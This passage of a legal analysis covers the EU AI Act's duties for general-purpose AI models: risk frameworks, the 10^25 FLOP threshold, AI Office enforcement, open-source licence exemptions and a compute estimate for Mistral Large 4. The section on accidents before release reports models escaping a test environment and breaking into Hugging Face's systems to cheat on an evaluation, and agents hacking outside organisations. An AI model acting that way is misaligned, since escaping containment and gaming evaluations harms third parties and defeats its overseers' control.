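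The company prepares two documents. The first is a framework that sets out how the company assesses risk, what level it accepts and what it will do as a model approaches that level. The framework is due within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release. The second is a report on the individual model, in which the company explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company submits this report to the AI Office by the time of release.

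Each company largely sets its own level of acceptable risk. The Code requires it to define measurable risk levels and justify them but sets no common maximum, so two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach different decisions. Much depends on whether the AI Office is able and willing to challenge a company's reasoning.

The Code also has rules on who inside a company answers for these decisions, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses them. Signatories must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report concentrates on how to divide the responsibilities because it identifies this as the least clear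 part of the commitment.

### Accidents before release

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan reported that they did so to cheat on their evaluation. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

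Whether the Act covers such cases is disputed. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. According to a New York Times analysis that Uuk summarises, this exemption makes it unclear whether the Act can be enforced in the case of the Hugging Face breach.

The Commission had taken a narrower view of the exemption before the incident. On its question-and-answer page, it pointed out that Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's "development", and that the duty to notify can arise before training ends. The Commission concluded that some duties apply early to models intended for the market.

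That is the better reading, because the word "development" would otherwise add very little to Article 55. It works less well for a model that a company builds and uses only outside the EU and never plans to sell in the EU. To apply it, the AI Office would have to show what the company intended to do with the model.

Under the reporting duty, the AI Office counts serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as incidents, including a model copying its own parameters out of the company. This clearly covers an attack on the developer. It less clearly covers an attack by the model on someone else, though such an attack would count if it seriously harmed property or disrupted critical infrastructure.

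### Whether 10^25 is the right line

Compute is easy to estimate before a model exists, when its capabilities cannot yet be tested, but it is a crude measure. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticises the Act's "unidimensional quantitative thresholds" as a significant shift from its originally technology-neutral design. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which put 98 statements to 166 experts, respondents generally agreed that regulators need several types of threshold for different purposes but disagreed about the role of training compute.

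The threshold includes some models it shouldn't and misses others it should include. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was very capable for its time but fell below the threshold. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reported that EU policymakers were considering updating the figure because of DeepSeek's rise.

The number of models above the threshold is also growing quickly. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more, and another 22 that it could not rule out. Its list ends in mid-2025, so the current number is certainly higher. Many of the estimates are rough, because developers often publish too little to calculate compute directly. Epoch inferred some of them from benchmark scores, using a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 on models with known compute.

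xAI's Grok-3 has the highest training compute estimate on the list, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 46 times the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold tenfold would only temporarily limit the number of models above it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, assuming that the compute of the largest training runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold every 18 months.

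Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, has a more basic objection. In *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025), Carey argues that the Act builds the uncertainty about these models into the law instead of resolving it, making systemic risk a "flexible yet uncertain legal category". The definition supports this argument, because a provider's status depends partly on what its competitors' best models can do, and those models change every few months.

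The 10^25 threshold can be criticised as crude, but it only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can rebut that presumption, and the Commission can change the threshold without reopening the whole Act or designate dangerous models that fall below it. This makes the threshold defensible as a trigger for telling the regulator about a model. It is less convincing as a trigger for the full set of duties, because those continue while the Commission considers a rebuttal. As the most advanced models move further above the threshold and more models cross it, more providers will have a good case for rebuttal, and the AI Office must assess each case individually.

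Replacing compute with a capability test would not make this easier. Models soon reach top scores on most benchmarks, and a provider could not run one on a model it has not yet trained. It seems more workable to keep compute as the trigger for notification and give more weight to capabilities afterwards, which the Act already allows.

### Enforcement capacity

All of this depends on the AI Office having enough people to read the reports and question them. Stan put the responsible unit's staff at 36 in late July 2026, roughly one for each model on Epoch's list. According to Uuk's summary, the New York Times counted about 40 people in the office's AI safety unit two months later and found that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement.

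Members of the European Parliament have complained about the results. Axel Voss, a German conservative, said on a POLITICO podcast that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Benifei's complaint concerns the reporting duty as much as the office's size, because more staff would not have helped if nobody had told them about the attack.

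The Commission has answered by pointing to its powers. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Act was "fully enforced" and that it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Regnier added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not address in these remarks whether 40 people are enough.

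The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, would advise the AI Office on testing and evaluating models, and that a confidential channel for whistleblowers had opened. The channel could reveal more about incidents inside a laboratory than extra inspectors would. The scientific panel, however, had only recently held its first meeting.

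Mätzler reports that the office has begun asking providers of systemic-risk models about their duties under Article 55, through additional questions in its August 2026 information requests.

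## What open-source providers are excused from

There is no recorded statement by Gross on open source either, so this section relies on the Act and the Guidelines. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) excuse providers that give a model away on open terms from up to three duties. These providers do not have to write the technical documentation for the authorities or prepare the information for downstream providers. Those based outside the EU also do not have to appoint an authorised representative in the EU to deal with the AI Office on their behalf.

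To use the exemption, a provider has to check its licence, what it has published about the model, and whether it makes money from access. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

### The licence

The Act has no single formal definition of open-source AI, as Euro Prospects points out. It refers to a "free and open-source licence" that gives people four rights over the model. If one is missing, the European Commission treats the provider as ineligible. The Guidelines explain the rights as follows:

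- **Access:** anyone can obtain the model without paying. The provider may verify users for security reasons but may not turn people away unfairly, for example because of their country of origin.
- **Use:** the provider does not charge for use or restrict it through intellectual property rights. It may require credit, and it may require anyone who passes the model on to keep the same terms.
- **Modification:** anyone can alter the model.
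- **Distribution:** anyone can pass on the original or a modified version. Unless the licence requires the same terms, they can release their version under a closed licence.

Standard software licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 meet this test, but many licences written for AI models do not. Mistral's non-production licence, introduced with its coding model Codestral, fails because it allows only research and other non-commercial use. Mistral said it introduced the licence because other companies were building high-margin products on its models without always contributing to Mistral's success. Meta's Llama 4 licence fails because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, and the Guidelines rule out such thresholds. They also rule out requiring a separate commercial licence for particular uses or banning redistribution.

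Safety terms are harder to judge. A provider may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the ban is proportionate and based on objective criteria. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, had asked for confirmation that RAIL licences, which prohibit a list of harmful uses, fall outside the definition. Under the Guidelines, a RAIL licence could meet the definition if its list is confined to serious risks, but a provider using one cannot be certain of that in advance.

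### Published information and payment

The provider must publish the model's parameters, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and information on its architecture and use. The information on use must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities, limitations and the technical means of integrating the model into other systems. The provider does not have to publish the training data.

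It also may not charge for the model, directly or indirectly. The Guidelines give these examples:

| Business model | Compatible with the exemption? |
|---|---|
| Free for academics, paid for businesses or large-scale users | No |
| Available only on the provider's own site, which charges or shows advertising | No |
| Users must buy support or maintenance to get the model | No |
| Users must hand over personal data for more than security | No |
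| Optional paid support, plug-ins or a premium version beside the free model | Yes |
| Transactions between microenterprises (very small companies) | Yes |

A company may sell a premium version with more features, but it may not charge businesses for the same version it gives to universities for free.

The payment condition has a weaker legal basis than the others. It comes from recital 103, while Articles 53(2) and 54(6) mention only the licence and the published information. A provider could argue that a recital cannot add a condition, much as Quintais argues about training abroad. The Commission could answer that the recital only explains what "free" means. Few companies would gain from winning this argument, because most of the excluded business models fail another condition. For instance, a dual licence restricts use, and a model available only on a paid site usually has no public weights.

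### Why some duties remain

The Guidelines give two reasons for the exemption, both taken from the Act's preamble. The first is that open models contribute to research and innovation and can bring economic growth. The second is that a provider that publishes the weights, architecture and usage information has already been highly transparent. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, a post for Linux Foundation Europe, calls the recognition of these economic benefits good news for the open-source community.

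The transparency argument works well for downstream providers, who can download the model and test it themselves. It is less convincing for the authorities, because the documentation meant for them also covers training methods, computing power and energy use, which a provider can keep private while publishing the weights. The AI Office can still request this information, but the provider may not have prepared it.

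The economic reason explains better than transparency why a foreign provider needs no representative, since open weights do not make a company on another continent easier to reach. Hiring a representative costs money, and a small project that earns nothing from its model might exclude the EU instead.

The copyright policy and the training-content summary remain compulsory because weights reveal little about the training data or how the developer respected copyright. For example, Mistral (2025) released Large 3, the predecessor of its current flagship, under Apache 2.0, which meets the exemption's licence condition. But the European Open Source AI Index's entry, *Mistral Large 3*, records no information on the model's pretraining or fine-tuning data.

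The French company in the earlier example could therefore drop the Model Documentation Form if it published its 12-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0 with proper usage information. It could keep offering paid access as an option, but it would still have to publish its list of 1,000 domains.

The Commission holds that an open licence is not a sufficient reason to excuse the provider of a systemic-risk model. Openness does not make a model less dangerous, though it may help outsiders find its flaws. The Act's preamble adds that measures to ensure compliance may be harder to carry out once a developer has released a model openly, so early notification is especially important for these models.

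### A worked case: Mistral Large 4

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026, available only through its API. It released the weights on Hugging Face on 29 October, according to a report published that day, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Until then, the model could not have qualified for the open-source exemptions under any licence, because its weights were not public. Offering access through an API counts as placing a model on the market, so Mistral's duties began with the preview.

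The licence is a modified MIT licence, which *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes in detail. Most companies may use, alter and redistribute the model, including commercially. But businesses that sell "model as a service" need a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. In such a service, customers reach a model through an interface or hosted endpoint and have substantial control over its inputs, parameters or training data.

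That exception disqualifies the licence, because the Guidelines list separate commercial licences for specific uses among their examples of terms that fail. The licence fails even though a hospital or software firm can run Large 4 free of charge. If Mistral charges hosting companies for their licences, the arrangement also resembles the dual licensing that the Guidelines count as monetisation. Mistral's own paid service, at $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens, would not be a problem by itself, because customers can download the weights instead.

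Whether Large 4 also carries systemic risk depends first on its training compute. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that training took roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Mistral gives the number of chips as 3,800. Each can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the theoretical maximum for 60 days is:

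3,800 × 60 × 86,400 × 2.5 × 10^15 ≈ 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP

Chips never run at full speed for two months. At 30% to 50% of full speed, the total is about 1.5 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the 10^25 threshold. The model would fall below it only if the chips averaged less than about 20% of full speed. The three more weeks of reinforcement learning that Mistral did before releasing the weights also count toward the total.

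The other estimation method leaves more doubt. Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, but Mistral says it uses only 49 billion for each token. By the usual approximation, it would have needed about 34 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, the number DeepSeek used for V3, would have taken 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The chips would then have averaged 9% of their peak speed, which seems too low unless they sat idle or spent much of the time on less efficient work. Large 4 is therefore probably above the threshold. The detailed technical report that Mistral promised could settle the question if it includes the token count.

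Large 4 would not be Mistral's first model in this range. Epoch AI estimated the original Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25, though it rates both figures as low-precision.

Mistral could still try to rebut the presumption by arguing that Large 4 is not among the most advanced models. It has good evidence, since Cornelißen reports that the model scored 26 on the general index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, compared with 59 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter might have sympathised. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, they said they wrote the chapter only for the 5 to 15 or so providers with the most advanced models.

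The preview's cybersecurity results weaken the argument. Mistral advertised it as one of the top five models on Artificial Analysis's index for finding and fixing security flaws. On one of the index's tests, which involves reproducing a real vulnerability and then patching it, the preview scored 82%, higher than any other model. Part of that lead is due to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scoring near zero because they declined the task. But cyberattacks are one of the four risks that signatories of the Code must always assess, so the Commission could reasonably give this result more weight than a general score.

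| Duty | Does it apply to Mistral for Large 4? |
|---|---|
| Documentation for authorities and downstream providers | Yes, because the licence fails |
| Copyright policy and public summary | Yes, under any licence |
| Authorised representative | No, because Mistral is based in France |
| Notification to the Commission | Probably, depending on training compute |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and security | Probably, unless compute is below the threshold or a rebuttal succeeds |

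A plain MIT licence would have changed only the first row, and only if the model carried no systemic risk.

### The developers' objection

Open-source advocates complain that the definition is too narrow and too hard to apply. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, criticises the Act's wording as reflecting a narrow interpretation of open source in AI. In 2024, before the Guidelines existed, EOLE, an open-source law event, found the meaning of "free and open-source" AI still uncertain. The Guidelines have answered much of this, but developers must still combine several texts to work out which obligations apply to them. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a community guide published two days after the duties began, draws on the Act, the Guidelines and the Code, and warns that it is not legal advice.

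The definition excludes much of what the industry calls open. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, requires a separate agreement once a group's revenue reaches $20 million, according to Cornelißen. Its licence therefore doesn't meet the definition either, and because Moonshot is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative.

The Commission's reply follows from the exemption's purpose, because it sees open-source licensing as a way to spread a model widely and encourage others to develop it further. A developer that reserves hosting for itself or its paying partners limits both. This seems right, and failing the test would be only a modest burden for a company like Mistral, which needs much of the documentation for its own customers anyway. Uncertainty about which licences qualify is a bigger problem for small projects without lawyers. They would benefit most from a list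 of approved licences. The submission in the German lobbying register included a request for the EU to confirm that licences recognised by the Open Source Initiative, such as MIT and Apache, qualify.

The same submission proposed that "monetisation" cover only the original provider's revenue from uses outside the open licence, so that paid hosting or fine-tuning under the licence would not count. The Guidelines partly follow this proposal by allowing optional paid services, but they treat compulsory support contracts, advertising and data collection as monetisation.

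### Weights that nobody can recall

Others worry that the Act is too lenient, because nobody can take back weights once people have downloaded them. If the Commission asks for a recall, a provider can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but the provider of an open model can only delete the files from its page, and existing copies will keep working.

Fixing a model has the same difficulty. Cornelißen notes that Mistral acknowledges Large 4 could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and that it plans to tighten the safeguards over the coming months. Anyone who runs the weights themselves gets these improvements only by installing a new version, which an attacker has no reason to do. Mistral measured an average refusal rate of 96.6% on malicious cyber requests, but a user with the weights can train the model to stop refusing at little cost.

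Mistral argues that open weights also protect people. A security team may need to prove that a flaw is real before fixing it, and a closed model may refuse to help or become unavailable during an incident. Before releasing the weights, Mistral had security firms, vetted partners and state authorities test a version with fewer restrictions. Such testing can find problems while the developer can still withhold the model.

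The exemption adds little to this danger, because it does not cover systemic-risk models and the documents it excuses providers from producing would not prevent misuse. The more serious gap is that a model below the compute threshold can still have dangerous capabilities, perhaps because a developer distilled it from a larger one. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but by then the weights may have been public for months. The basic duties in Article 53 do not require providers to test for dangerous capabilities before release.
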